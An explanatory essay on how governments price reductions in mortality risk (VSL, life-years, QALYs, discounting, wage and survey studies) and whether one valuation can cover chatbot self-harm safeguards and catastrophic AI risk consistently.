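# Valuing lives consistently across present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

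## What a price on a life means and what consistency would require

Governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death to weigh safety measures against their cost. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what a group of people would together pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. US regulators apply it to road safety, air pollution and food. Governments now face two very different risks from artificial intelligence (AI), present harms and possible catastrophe, and it is not obvious that one method can cover both.

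The first risk comes from chatbots. Suppose a company trains its system to recognise users who are thinking of harming themselves, refuse to help them do it, and refer them to a crisis line. Some people who would have died this year would live. The other risk is a global catastrophe, which Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they estimate would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. A cut of 0.1 points would have a 999 in 1,000 chance of preventing no catastrophe.

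### From small payments to one life

Take 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard. On average the hazard will kill one of them. If each would pay $1,000 to remove it, the group would pay $10 million in all, and would expect one death fewer. One person's payment gives the same figure:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the probability of death = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

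Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for a stated benefit. Economists infer it from behaviour, such as taking a riskier job for higher pay (revealed preference), or ask about it in surveys (stated preference).

Regulators did not always price lives this way. W. Kip Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, recalls a 1982 dispute over a US workplace safety rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had priced each prevented death at the victim's lost earnings and medical bills, which leaves out most of what people value in staying alive. On that basis the rule cost more than it was worth, and the White House budget office rejected it. Officials brought in Viscusi, an economist, to settle the dispute. He used a VSL of $3 million instead, about ten times the earlier figure, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

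The $10 million is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, and it is a poor guide to what anyone would pay to save a particular person. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death probably does not have $10 million to escape certain death, and would hardly accept certain death in return for that sum. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* makes this point and adds that the agency's rules typically change a person's risk by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. The agency once proposed replacing the term VSL, because it suggests a mugger's "Your money or your life!", with a price per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk.

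For an individual, the risk reduction from the catastrophe programme falls well inside that range. Shulman and Thornley calculate that a 0.1-point cut in catastrophe risk lowers each American's risk of death over the decade by about 0.055 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 18,000 a year. The programme is unusual because the deaths it aims to prevent would all come at once.

### Statistical and identified lives

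People give far more to save someone they can picture. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, and predicted that "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her." Few people, he thought, would donate on hearing that without a sales tax hospitals will decline and preventable deaths will rise slightly. According to a post on Econlib, he also observed that communities spend millions to rescue a trapped miner but refuse $200,000 for a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average. Schelling did not think this irrational. Abandoning a known victim is a different act from running a small risk on the road, and a community may reasonably pay more to avoid it.

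The lives saved by a chatbot safeguard are statistical, like those saved by the catastrophe programme. News reports and lawsuits name people who died after talking to a chatbot, but a safeguard can only protect future users, whom nobody can yet name. The exception is when a company can see that a particular user is in danger. That user is much closer to the trapped miner, and a duty to rescue may apply whatever the VSL is.

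### Years of life, health and time

A VSL gives the same weight to a death at 17 and a death at 80. The value of a statistical life year (VSLY) instead puts a price on one expected year of life. Viscusi describes the VSL as containing a stream of values, one for each expected year, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). The crudest way to get the yearly figure is to divide the VSL by the years a person has left, so a VSL of $10 million for someone with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year. At that rate, saving someone with 60 years left is worth $15 million and saving someone with 15 years left is worth $3.75 million. Cass Sunstein's *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay* (2004) argued that governments should count in years for this reason, accepting lower benefits for programmes that protect the elderly and higher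 ones for those that protect children. If chatbot safeguards mainly save teenagers, counting in years raises their estimated benefit.

Health systems usually count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health scores 1, death scores 0, and a year of illness falls in between. Two years at 0.5 make one QALY. A health system's cost-effectiveness threshold is the most it will normally pay for one QALY. Researchers in the United States often cite $50,000, a figure from the mid-1990s that Shulman and Thornley consider arbitrary and out of date. That is a fifth of the $250,000 in the example above, so an analyst who switches units can change the answer without any new evidence about the programme.

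Money and deaths also arrive at different times. To compare future amounts with present ones, analysts discount them, reducing them by a yearly percentage called the discount rate, r. An amount due in t years is divided by (1 + r) raised to the power t. The chapter *Time and Life* calculates that $10,000 due in 50 years is worth about $2,300 today at 3% and $300 at 7%. The right rate has long been in dispute. Discounting also raises the VSLY, because later years count for less and each year must therefore account for more of the total. At 3%, 40 years are equivalent to about 23, and the $250,000 becomes roughly $433,000.

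### Weighing benefits against costs

Cost-benefit analysis compares a programme's costs with its benefits, both measured in money. The benefit-cost ratio is benefits divided by costs, and a ratio above 1 means the programme is worth more than it costs. EPA's rationale for the test is that if total benefits exceed total costs, those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose. Nobody has to pay the compensation, and the test doesn't account for who gains and who loses.

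Shulman and Thornley estimate that their programme's 0.1-percentage-point cut in catastrophe risk would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, because a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population. At a deliberately low VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Assuming that all the costs fall today and all the benefits arrive after ten years, and discounting at 7%, they get a benefit of $646 billion against a cost of $400 billion, a ratio of about 1.6. At $100,000 per QALY instead, the same cut is worth about $412 billion, only slightly more than the programme's cost.

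Everything here depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. Break-even analysis is useful when an input is this uncertain, because it calculates how many deaths a programme must prevent for its benefits to equal its cost, which gives sceptics a specific figure to dispute. With a VSL of $10 million, a chatbot safeguard that costs $30 million a year (an invented figure) breaks even at three deaths prevented a year. The $400 billion programme breaks even at 40,000 expected American deaths prevented, which requires lowering the chance of catastrophe by about 0.02 percentage points, or about 0.04 with Shulman and Thornley's discounting.

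Leaving out a benefit because it is uncertain amounts to pricing it at zero. Lisa Robinson of Harvard makes this criticism of the EPA in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. In January 2026, the EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health gains from cutting fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. For one particulate standard, its earlier central estimates for 2032 were $590 million in costs and more than $22 billion in benefits. Regulators could leave out the benefits of reducing present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk for the same reason, especially those of reducing catastrophic risk.

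### Two meanings of consistency

An agency might call itself consistent because it pays the same price for every expected death avoided, whoever the person and whatever the cause. It might also call itself consistent because it always bases the price on what the people at risk would pay to reduce that risk. These policies can set different prices because willingness to pay varies. When Viscusi wrote in 2015, the average value of a statistical life (VSL) in US labour-market studies was about $9 million, but it was far lower for workers in dangerous jobs and $20 million or more for some in safe jobs. In *Valuing Life*, Sunstein concludes that strictly following willingness to pay implies a higher VSL for cancer, which people especially fear, and for programmes that mostly benefit the wealthy, though he seriously qualifies the conclusion about the wealthy. EPA's default is a single figure regardless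 of age or income. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about fears of a disaster at a particle accelerator, defends another kind of uniform price, in which a life's value does not change with the probability of losing it.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has recently tried both policies. CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) set the VSL at $13 million for adults and $26 million for children. The commission relied on five publications in which people would pay between 1.2 and 2.9 times as much to reduce a child's risk as an adult's. It saw the use of willingness to pay for both the adult figure and the multiplier as a strength. But children have no money of their own, so the studies measured what parents would pay, which was a small departure from valuing a risk by what the person facing it would pay.

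In February 2026, CPSC's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) restored one figure for all ages, partly to match other agencies. It criticized the evidence for a higher child value as a handful of surveys, some of parents in Milan and Orlando and none about injuries from products. It also objected that the value of a person's life would halve on their eighteenth birthday. For a safeguard that prevents ten expected deaths among under-18s, the change cuts the benefit from $260 million to $130 million. The evidence for doubling does look thin, which is a reason to distrust the multiplier, but it doesn't show that parents value risks to their children and to themselves equally.

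Who pays also matters. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, imagines a poor group with a VSL of $1 million, a rich group with a VSL of $20 million, and a government that uses $10 million for everyone. The poor group gains from government safety grants, because the government values removing a 1-in-100,000 risk at $100 per person, while members of the group would pay only $10. But if a rule makes cars more expensive and buyers bear the full cost, poor buyers must spend $100 on something worth $10 to them. Sunstein allows an exception where people lack information or misjudge their own interests, which could well apply to someone in a suicidal crisis. An AI safeguard that raises subscription prices resembles the car rule, while a treasury-funded catastrophe programme is closer to the grants, provided the money is not taken from something the poor need more.

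### How unequal prices can cost lives

The strongest practical argument for a single price comes from fixed budgets. Suppose that a government has $140 million and four projects to choose from, all with invented figures:

| Project | Cost | Expected deaths avoided | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chatbot safeguard | $40 million | 10 | $4 million |
| Advanced chatbot safeguard | $60 million | 3 | $20 million |
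| First catastrophe measure | $40 million | 8 | $5 million |
| Second catastrophe measure | $60 million | 6 | $10 million |

If the government will pay up to $20 million to prevent a death from self-harm but only $8 million to prevent a death in a catastrophe, it funds both safeguards and the first catastrophe measure, and avoids 21 expected deaths. With a single limit of $12 million, it drops the advanced safeguard, funds the second catastrophe measure, and avoids 24 expected deaths for the same money. The unequal limits therefore result in three more expected deaths. A higher limit for catastrophes than for self-harm could just as easily lose lives, by underfunding self-harm prevention.

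Real spending has shown much larger gaps. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected estimates for 587 American measures and found a median cost per year of life saved of $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxins. A related study, which the think tank NCPA summarised, took 185 measures that together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved 1,230,000. The figures are three decades old, and the second study relied on expert estimates of how widely each measure was used, but errors in those estimates would have to be very large to account for a twofold gap.

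Someone can accept this arithmetic and still defend unequal prices. People may care more about some deaths than others, and a public body that ignores this overrides the preferences on which the VSL rests. The argument for equal prices also assumes that money can move from one use to another. Cancelling a safeguard that a chatbot company pays for does not fund pandemic monitoring or AI safety research, so comparing their costs per death shows that society's spending is lopsided but does not give any one official the means to correct it. Where a single treasury funds both, unequal prices do lead to more deaths, and whoever wants to favour one group has to justify it. The CPSC's 2026 notice suggests a way to do this openly, by using one VSL for everybody and letting an agency give priority to children as a declared policy choice, outside the calculation.

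## Wage studies and the official figures built on them

US agencies take the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly from studies of pay. If employers must pay extra to fill jobs with a higher risk of death, the extra pay measures what workers want in return for that risk. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, call this pay difference the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own health and safety. An official valuing a chatbot safeguard or a programme against AI catastrophe would probably begin with a figure derived from the wages of people such as roofers and truck drivers.

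### From pay to a VSL

Economists begin with data on thousands of individual workers, covering their pay, age, schooling, occupation and industry. They give each worker a death rate for that type of job, usually in deaths per 100,000 full-time workers a year. Then they fit an equation such as this one:

ln(hourly wage) = a + b × death rate + c × other characteristics of the worker and the job

The main coefficient, b, is roughly the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more death per 100,000 workers, because the equation uses the logarithm of the wage. Viscusi, in *Using data from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, describes the key question as how much additional pay goes with additional risk, after controlling for everything else about the job and the worker.

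Suppose, with invented figures, that workers earn $25 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or $50,000, and that b is 0.002. One more death per 100,000 then goes with 0.2% more pay, which is $100 a year. A group of 100,000 such workers would receive $10 million between them for accepting one more expected death:

VSL = b × hourly wage × 2,000 hours × 100,000 workers = 0.002 × $25 × 2,000 × 100,000 = $10 million

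Treating that $10 million as a measure of workers' preferences requires a theory of the job market. Safety costs employers money, so a firm that spends less on it can offer higher wages, and workers choose among the offers. Suppose jobs pay $100 more for an extra 1-in-100,000 risk. A worker who would accept that risk for $60 is better off moving to a riskier job, and one who would want $150 is better off moving to a safer one. Workers keep moving until the market rate roughly matches their own, and b then measures how much pay they want for a small change in risk.

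The effect of fatal risk on pay is small compared with other influences. About 3.5 of every 100,000 full-time US workers died from injuries at work in 2023. In the example, a worker facing that average risk earns about $350 a year more than someone in a job with no fatal risk. Schooling and experience often change pay by thousands of dollars, so a slight error in accounting for them can exceed the $350.

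Random errors in the death rates push b towards zero. Researchers long introduced such errors by giving each worker the average death rate of a whole industry, so an accountant at a mining company had the same recorded risk as a miner. In 1992 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began a census of fatal injuries at work, which lets researchers calculate death rates for each combination of industry and occupation. Viscusi credits the census with making wage-based VSLs less uncertain.

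### Objections to wage studies

Workers can ask for extra pay only for dangers they know about. If they underrate the differences in risk between jobs, the VSL will be too low, and if they exaggerate them, it will be too high. Defenders of the method reply that workers need only a rough sense of which jobs are dangerous. In a 1984 experiment by Viscusi and Charles O'Connor, chemical workers who read warning labels for more hazardous substances wanted higher pay to handle them. The defenders' reply is more convincing for falls and machinery than for diseases that take decades to appear.

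Some critics doubt that the extra pay exists. In the blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a reader of the economist Peter Dorman's work says there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for riskier jobs. Dorman and Paul Hagstrom reported in 1998 that the extra pay largely disappeared outside unionised workplaces once they controlled for differences between industries. But if each worker's death rate is an industry average, controlling for industry removes much of the variation in risk needed to estimate the extra pay. The newer rates by industry and occupation reduce this problem because they vary within each industry.

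Another problem is that people who mind risk less, or who are better at avoiding accidents, are more likely to take dangerous jobs, so their pay may be a poor guide to what a cautious person would want. High earners also tend to choose safe jobs. If the regression misses part of what makes them productive, it will underestimate the extra pay for danger, and the VSL will be too low. Researchers can reduce these biases by following the same people as they change jobs, which removes the effect of any traits that stay constant. Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues did this in 2012 and got VSLs between $4 million and $10 million.

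Even studies that follow workers over time leave out people who don't work, while regulators often have to value risks to children and the very old, as Kniesner and Viscusi observe in *A Tale of the Tails*. Weak competition between employers is another worry, since a worker with few alternatives may accept danger for less pay than they would otherwise want. *The Value of Statistical Life and Quantification of Labor Market Frictions* (2026) treats VSL studies as evidence of how large such frictions are.

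The objection with the largest estimated effect is publication bias. Researchers who find that workers accept lower pay for more danger will suspect a mistake and may not publish the result, while an equally mistaken estimate on the high side can easily be published. This makes the average of the published studies too high. Hristos Doucouliagos, T. D. Stanley and Margaret Giles calculated in 2012 that correcting for this bias cuts the average wage-based VSL by 70–80%, which would reduce a $14 million VSL to roughly $3 million or $4 million. Viscusi replied in 2015 that studies using the newer census of deaths are much less affected by this bias, and that their corrected range includes the figures that agencies use.

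The dispute matters a great deal for catastrophe spending. Shulman and Thornley's programme had a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.6 at a VSL of $7 million. At $3.5 million the ratio is about 0.8, so by that calculation the programme's costs exceed its benefits. The better data favour Viscusi's side, but he helped create much of this literature, and the correction depends on assumptions about studies that nobody has seen.

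### The official figures

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives a figure of $9.1 million for 2012. DOT has kept the method it adopted in 2013, so the increase comes entirely from changes in prices and real incomes.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same figure. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. HHS starts from a literature review that found values from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, takes the midpoint, about $9 million, and adjusts it for inflation and income. It also assumes that the VSL will grow with real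 earnings, by about 1.1% a year, so it values a death prevented in 2035 at $15.6 million.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on much older evidence. In the mortality appendix to its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, EPA (2024) recommends a VSL of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. This is the mean of a distribution fitted to 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys. EPA concedes that the studies may reflect outdated preferences and contain considerable measurement error. From 2004 to 2008 its air office used a lower VSL, which EPA puts at $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, compared with the official $7.4 million. The agency then returned to the older figure because it had been peer reviewed. Milford (2026), in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, reports that recent EPA rules used $12 million.

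| Agency | Central VSL | Price year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | $14.2 million | 2025 | Method adopted in 2013, updated for prices and incomes |
| HHS | $14.1 million | 2025 | Literature review, updated for prices and incomes |
| EPA guidelines | $10.7 million | 2022 | 26 estimates published from 1974 to 1991 |

In 2025 prices, EPA's $10.7 million is about $11.8 million, so the three agencies' figures are within about 20% of one another. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since all three draw on the same kind of research. EPA's 26 estimates run from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. Two of them, $5.6 million and $16.35 million, come from Moore and Viscusi's 1988 work and differ because they use different counts of workplace deaths. None of the 26 is zero or negative, although noisy studies of a small effect should produce a few such estimates. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026)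 argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* that taking the median of such divergent results creates an illusion of consensus.

At HHS's central VSL, the invented $30 million chatbot safeguard from the previous section must prevent 2.1 deaths a year to break even. It must prevent 4.5 at the low VSL and 1.4 at the high one. Before discounting, the $400 billion catastrophe programme must prevent about 28,000 expected American deaths at the central VSL, 61,000 at the low one and 19,000 at the high one. If an agency applies the same VSL to both programmes, its choice of figure affects whether each is worth its cost but not how they rank.

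It is harder to say whether one VSL fits both risks. EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, new or catastrophic. Job risks are fairly voluntary, and they kill workers a few at a time. A global catastrophe caused by AI would be involuntary and new. The risk from a teenager's attachment to a chatbot fits neither pattern well. EPA found no consensus on whether voluntariness and control raise or lower the value people place on safety, or by how much. Its scientific advisers accepted adjusting the main estimate only for rising incomes and for delay, and EPA leaves all other adjustments to side calculations.

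### From lives to years

Analysts who turn a VSL into a value of a statistical life year (VSLY) usually assume that every remaining year has the same value. With T years left and a discount rate r, the VSLY is then:

VSLY = VSL ÷ [1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)ᵀ]

The sum in brackets is the number of discounted years. For a VSL of $10 million and 40 remaining years, the arithmetic gives:

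| Discount rate | Discounted years | VSLY |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $250,000 |
| 3% | 23.1 | $433,000 |
| 7% | 13.3 | $750,000 |
| 10% | 9.8 | $1.02 million |

The VSLY rises with the rate because the wage data fix the total at $10 million, however heavily the analyst discounts the later years.

Viscusi's 2026 paper on the VSLY, whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog, compares this division with a new method that estimates the value of a discounted life year directly from labour-market data and gives higher figures. Using death rates by industry and occupation, he gets $600,000 to $800,000 per year of life at a 3% discount rate, and somewhat less with death rates adjusted for age. At 10% the VSLY more than doubles, much as in the table. Without discounting it is substantially lower, and he concludes that leaving out discounting greatly understates the value of a year.

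HHS still calculates the value of a life-year by dividing the value of a statistical life by discounted remaining life expectancy. Kearsley uses a 40-year-old with 40.7 expected years left, which is equal to 23.1 years discounted at 3% and 13.7 at 7%. Dividing $14.1 million by these gives $611,000 and $1,030,000 a year. An analyst who uses the second figure must also discount at 7% when counting the years a programme saves. Combining the $1,030,000 with undiscounted years would inflate the benefit of anything that protects the young.

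Discounting also narrows the gap between young and old. Without it, someone with 60 years left counts for four times as much as someone with 15. At a 3% discount rate, their remaining years are valued at about $12 million and $5.2 million, a ratio of 2.3 to one. Counting years instead of lives therefore raises the value of a programme that protects mainly teenagers by less than it would without discounting.

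EPA declines to use the VSLY for its main estimates. Some wage studies find that the VSL rises until middle age and then falls, others find no clear relationship with age, and a few find that it keeps rising. If a 60-year-old would pay as much as a 30-year-old to remove the same risk, each of the older person's remaining years must be worth more, and a constant VSLY is wrong. Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk*, shows that values per life, per life year and per quality-adjusted life year can all describe the same reduction in risk accurately. They can become inaccurate when an analyst estimates one of them from 40-year-olds and holds it constant for everybody.

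### Why health systems pay less

HHS also calculates a value per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) by weighting each future year by average health. At a 3% discount rate, a 40-year-old's 23.1 discounted years become 19.5 QALYs, and $14.1 million divided by 19.5 gives about $726,000. Health economists in the United States usually judge treatments against $50,000 or $100,000 per QALY. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, has a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until the UK government agreed to raise it in a December 2025 deal with the United States on drug prices. At $1.33 to the pound, the new range is about $33,000 to $47,000, so HHS's figure is 15 to 22 times as high.

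Much of the gap comes from how much health is being bought at once. At $726,000 per QALY, a thousandth of a QALY, or about nine hours of healthy life, costs $726. Many people could pay that for a little safety, but hardly anyone earning $50,000 a year could pay $726,000 for a whole year of life, however much they wanted it. The VSL scales small payments up to a full life, while a health system has to pay for whole courses of treatment from a budget set by someone else.

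The health service has a fixed budget, so if NICE approves an expensive drug, hospitals have to cut something else. NICE's threshold should reflect the health that other patients lose as a result. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service gained about one QALY for every £13,000 of extra spending. On that estimate, a drug costing £30,000 per QALY displaces more health than it provides. A regulator who makes companies pay for safety isn't drawing on that budget and has less reason to adopt NICE's threshold.

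The gap may also mean that health budgets are too small. If people would pay $726,000 for a QALY, they should want higher taxes or premiums until the least cost-effective treatment funded costs about that much per QALY. If they don't, it may be because they would be paying for other people's treatment, or because wage studies overstate what they would pay. Nobody has settled how much of the gap each of these explains.

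The value placed on a QALY can decide whether catastrophe spending is justified. At $100,000 per QALY, Shulman and Thornley's programme only just covers its $400 billion cost. Scaled to the top of the NICE range, its benefit falls to about $190 billion, and at HHS's $726,000 it rises to about $3 trillion. A government that used the HHS figure for chatbot safeguards and the NICE figure for catastrophe prevention would be valuing the same year of life very differently, and would need a reason connected to who pays.

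### The child VSL dispute

Wage studies can't supply a value for children, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tried to fill the gap with 2024 guidance that doubled the adult figure to about $26 million. In its withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2026), CPSC cited the sudden drop in value at 18 and the thin evidence. It also noted that the four surveys behind the doubling asked about deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and foodborne illness, while CPSC regulates products such as cots and window blinds, and that some of the differences between child and adult values were not statistically significant. It added that the guidance never defined a child, although US product rules and laws use ages from 12 to 21.

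CPSC also worried that a new multiplier would give opponents another target in court and make the agency look as if it were inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted. An appeals court had recently thrown out its rule on window coverings, partly because of arithmetic mistakes in the cost-benefit analysis. The commission added that a February 2025 executive order now binds it to White House guidance on regulatory analysis that it had previously said did not apply to it.

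The withdrawal doesn't remove the problem, because a single VSL for all ages is also a guess about children, whom no wage study covers. Surveys of parents, which the next section examines, are among the few sources of direct evidence, and the studies CPSC used in 2024 all gave a higher value for children than for adults. White House guidance also advises agencies to value children's lives at least as highly as adults'. Children lose more years when they die, though discounting limits how much this adds. A ten-year-old has about 69 years left, or 29 after discounting at 3%. At HHS's $611,000 a year, those years are worth $17.7 million, about a quarter more than the adult VSL. A value of $26 million needs a further reason, such as parents valuing their children's safety above their own.

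### When an agency stops counting

EPA went much further in January 2026. In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, some of which power data centres, it stopped pricing the health gains from cutting fine particles and ozone. EPA (2026) argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It especially criticised the shortcut of multiplying each ton of avoided pollution by an average health benefit, since a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than one released over empty land. It also considers the effects of pollution below the national air standards too uncertain to value. The agency will keep counting tons until it has enough confidence in its models to price the health gains again.

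In its turbine analysis, EPA put the cost of the rule's stricter limits at $19.4 million over 2025–2032, at a 3% discount rate, and the savings from its looser limits at $53 million to $106 million. The result is a net saving of $34 million to $87 million. EPA reported changes in nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, only in tons, not dollars, so the net saving does not account for any deaths the looser limits might cause.

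Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer that EPA has published ranges and probability distributions for its health estimates for decades, and that its software produces them routinely. They also object that costs are uncertain too but are treated differently. The turbine analysis gives cost uncertainty six lines and still reports the costs in dollars. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". Officials may still consider benefits reported in tons, but those benefits cannot be included in a total in dollars.

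Milford found two more cases. EPA proposed weaker limits on ethylene oxide, a carcinogen released by sterilisation plants, and finalised weaker limits for waste incinerators than it had planned, both without valuing the health effects. Outside researchers still value such effects. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published by Resources for the Future in November 2026, estimates the air-quality benefits lost through repealing vehicle and power-plant standards at about $780 billion.

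The evidence EPA set aside is far stronger than any available for AI. Its earlier turbine proposal estimated deaths from particle pollution using two studies, one of 1.6 million adults and the other of 68.5 million people on Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people. No comparable data exist on chatbots and suicide, and none can exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Estimates of lives saved by AI safety rules would fall well short of EPA's new standard of confidence, so a government that wants to treat AI risks consistently with other risks has to decide whether to follow EPA's earlier practice or its new one.

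### Casualty thresholds in AI law

Frontier AI laws contain numbers that look like prices for lives. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where an AI model could materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold gives $20 million per person in California and $10 million in the original New York bill, on either side of HHS's $14.1 million.

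The resemblance is a coincidence. The thresholds determine which risks developers must assess and disclose, so legislators did not have to decide how much anyone should spend to prevent a death. The laws also count a serious injury the same as a death, whereas DOT values a serious injury at about a tenth of the VSL. At DOT's figures, fifty deaths are worth about $710 million and fifty serious injuries about $75 million, yet the laws set both at the same threshold as $1 billion of damage. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys little property does not meet the threshold, and one that kills 50,000 is treated the same as one that kills 51. Because California's definition requires a single incident, a chatbot that contributed to a hundred separate suicides would not meet it, however highly the state valued those lives.

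## Surveys of what people would pay for safety

Wage studies can price only the risks that people take at work, so economists have to use surveys to estimate what parents would pay to protect a child from a harmful chatbot, or what anyone would pay for a lower chance of an AI catastrophe. Surveys can cover any risk, including one that has never happened. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and they often give much the same answer whether the benefit is small or large.

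### How the questions work

Most of these surveys use contingent valuation. Researchers describe a programme that would reduce some risk, name a price and ask whether the respondent would pay it. They assign prices at random to see how fast support falls as the price rises. In a hypothetical survey where 60% of people accept $100 and 40% accept $200, the median respondent would pay roughly $150. Researchers often then ask those who said yes about double the price, and those who said no about half, to narrow down the most each person would pay.

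In a choice experiment, respondents pick among several options, often including no change, that differ in cost and in features such as the size of the risk reduction. A statistical model estimates how much each feature adds to an option's appeal, and willingness to pay is a ratio:

willingness to pay = appeal added by the risk reduction ÷ appeal lost per dollar of cost

Suppose removing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death adds 1 point to an option's appeal and each dollar of cost subtracts 0.01 points. People would then pay up to $100 to remove the risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million.

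Researchers judge the answers by checking whether people would pay more for a bigger cut in risk (a scope test) and whether hypothetical answers match what people do with real money. In theory, payments for small cuts in risk should be almost proportional to the size of the cut. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk should pay nearly $200 to remove a 2-in-100,000 risk, since neither sum makes much difference to a household budget.

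### A year of life under different patterns of risk

A ten-year programme against catastrophe and better heart treatment can add the same amount to life expectancy, but the first lowers risk for only a decade, while the second helps mostly in old age. *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy* (Hammitt and Tunçel, 2023) surveyed 1,052 Americans aged 20 to 69 to find out whether people care about the difference. The survey described a cut in risk that lasts one decade, a cut of the same size in every later decade, and a cut of the same percentage in every later decade, which helps most in old age. The gains in life expectancy were about 7, 18 or 28 days, and respondents would pay over ten years.

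When all three patterns offered the same gain, 20% of respondents consistently preferred the cuts that help most in old age, 12% preferred the one-decade cut and 13% didn't mind. Across the whole sample, however, the pattern made no significant difference to what people would pay. They valued a year of life at about $500,000 on average, fairly close to the $433,000 that a $10 million VSL implies at a 3% discount rate. This is some evidence for using the same VSLY whether a programme protects people for a decade or permanently.

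The average depends heavily on a few people who would pay very large amounts. In Hammitt and Tunçel's main model, the mean payment is about 200 times the median, which implies a mean of about $2,000 a year for an extra 18 days of life and a median of about $10. A simpler model that doesn't need to convert the median to a mean gave values only about 25% lower. This is reassuring, but both models use the same few high answers.

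People would also pay only about twice as much for a gain of 28 days as for a gain of 7, so the implied value of a year of life falls from $833,000 to $400,000. Earlier surveys that asked directly about life expectancy produced far lower values. Hammitt and Tunçel cite work from the 1990s that valued an extra year of life at age 75 at $1,500 or less, and a study by Desaigues and colleagues of air pollution in nine European cities that valued a year of life in western Europe at about €41,000.

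### Paying for other people's safety

Most people who worry about chatbots and self-harm are probably worried about somebody else. Gun violence is similar, and economists have already estimated what people would pay to reduce it. Cook, Jeuland and Ludwig (2025), in *Valuing the benefits of reducing firearm violence in the United States*, asked 660 American adults to vote in a hypothetical state referendum on a package of measures against gun crime. Some respondents read that the package would cut gun violence by 20%, others by 40%. Each saw a yearly tax increase of $75, $200, $500 or $1,200, followed by a second price.

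The average household would pay $744 a year for a 20% cut in gun violence, or $97.6 billion nationally. That is about twice the $47.2 billion found by the more common method, which adds up medical bills, lost earnings, and deaths multiplied by a VSL. These figures imply that a 20% cut would prevent about 4,000 deaths a year, so people would pay around $25 million per death avoided. Part of that amount is for fewer injuries and robberies and for relief from fear. Over a third of respondents said that the risk of gun violence had influenced where they chose to live.

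If chatbot self-harm frightens families in the same way, multiplying deaths by a VSL could miss a large part of the benefit of preventing it. But the amounts people said they would pay also reflected fears that don't match the danger. In Cook and colleagues' survey, 43% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that they would become a victim of gun violence within five years, while official crime surveys imply a figure nearer 1%. Answers to a survey about chatbots taken just after a widely reported death would partly reflect the news coverage.

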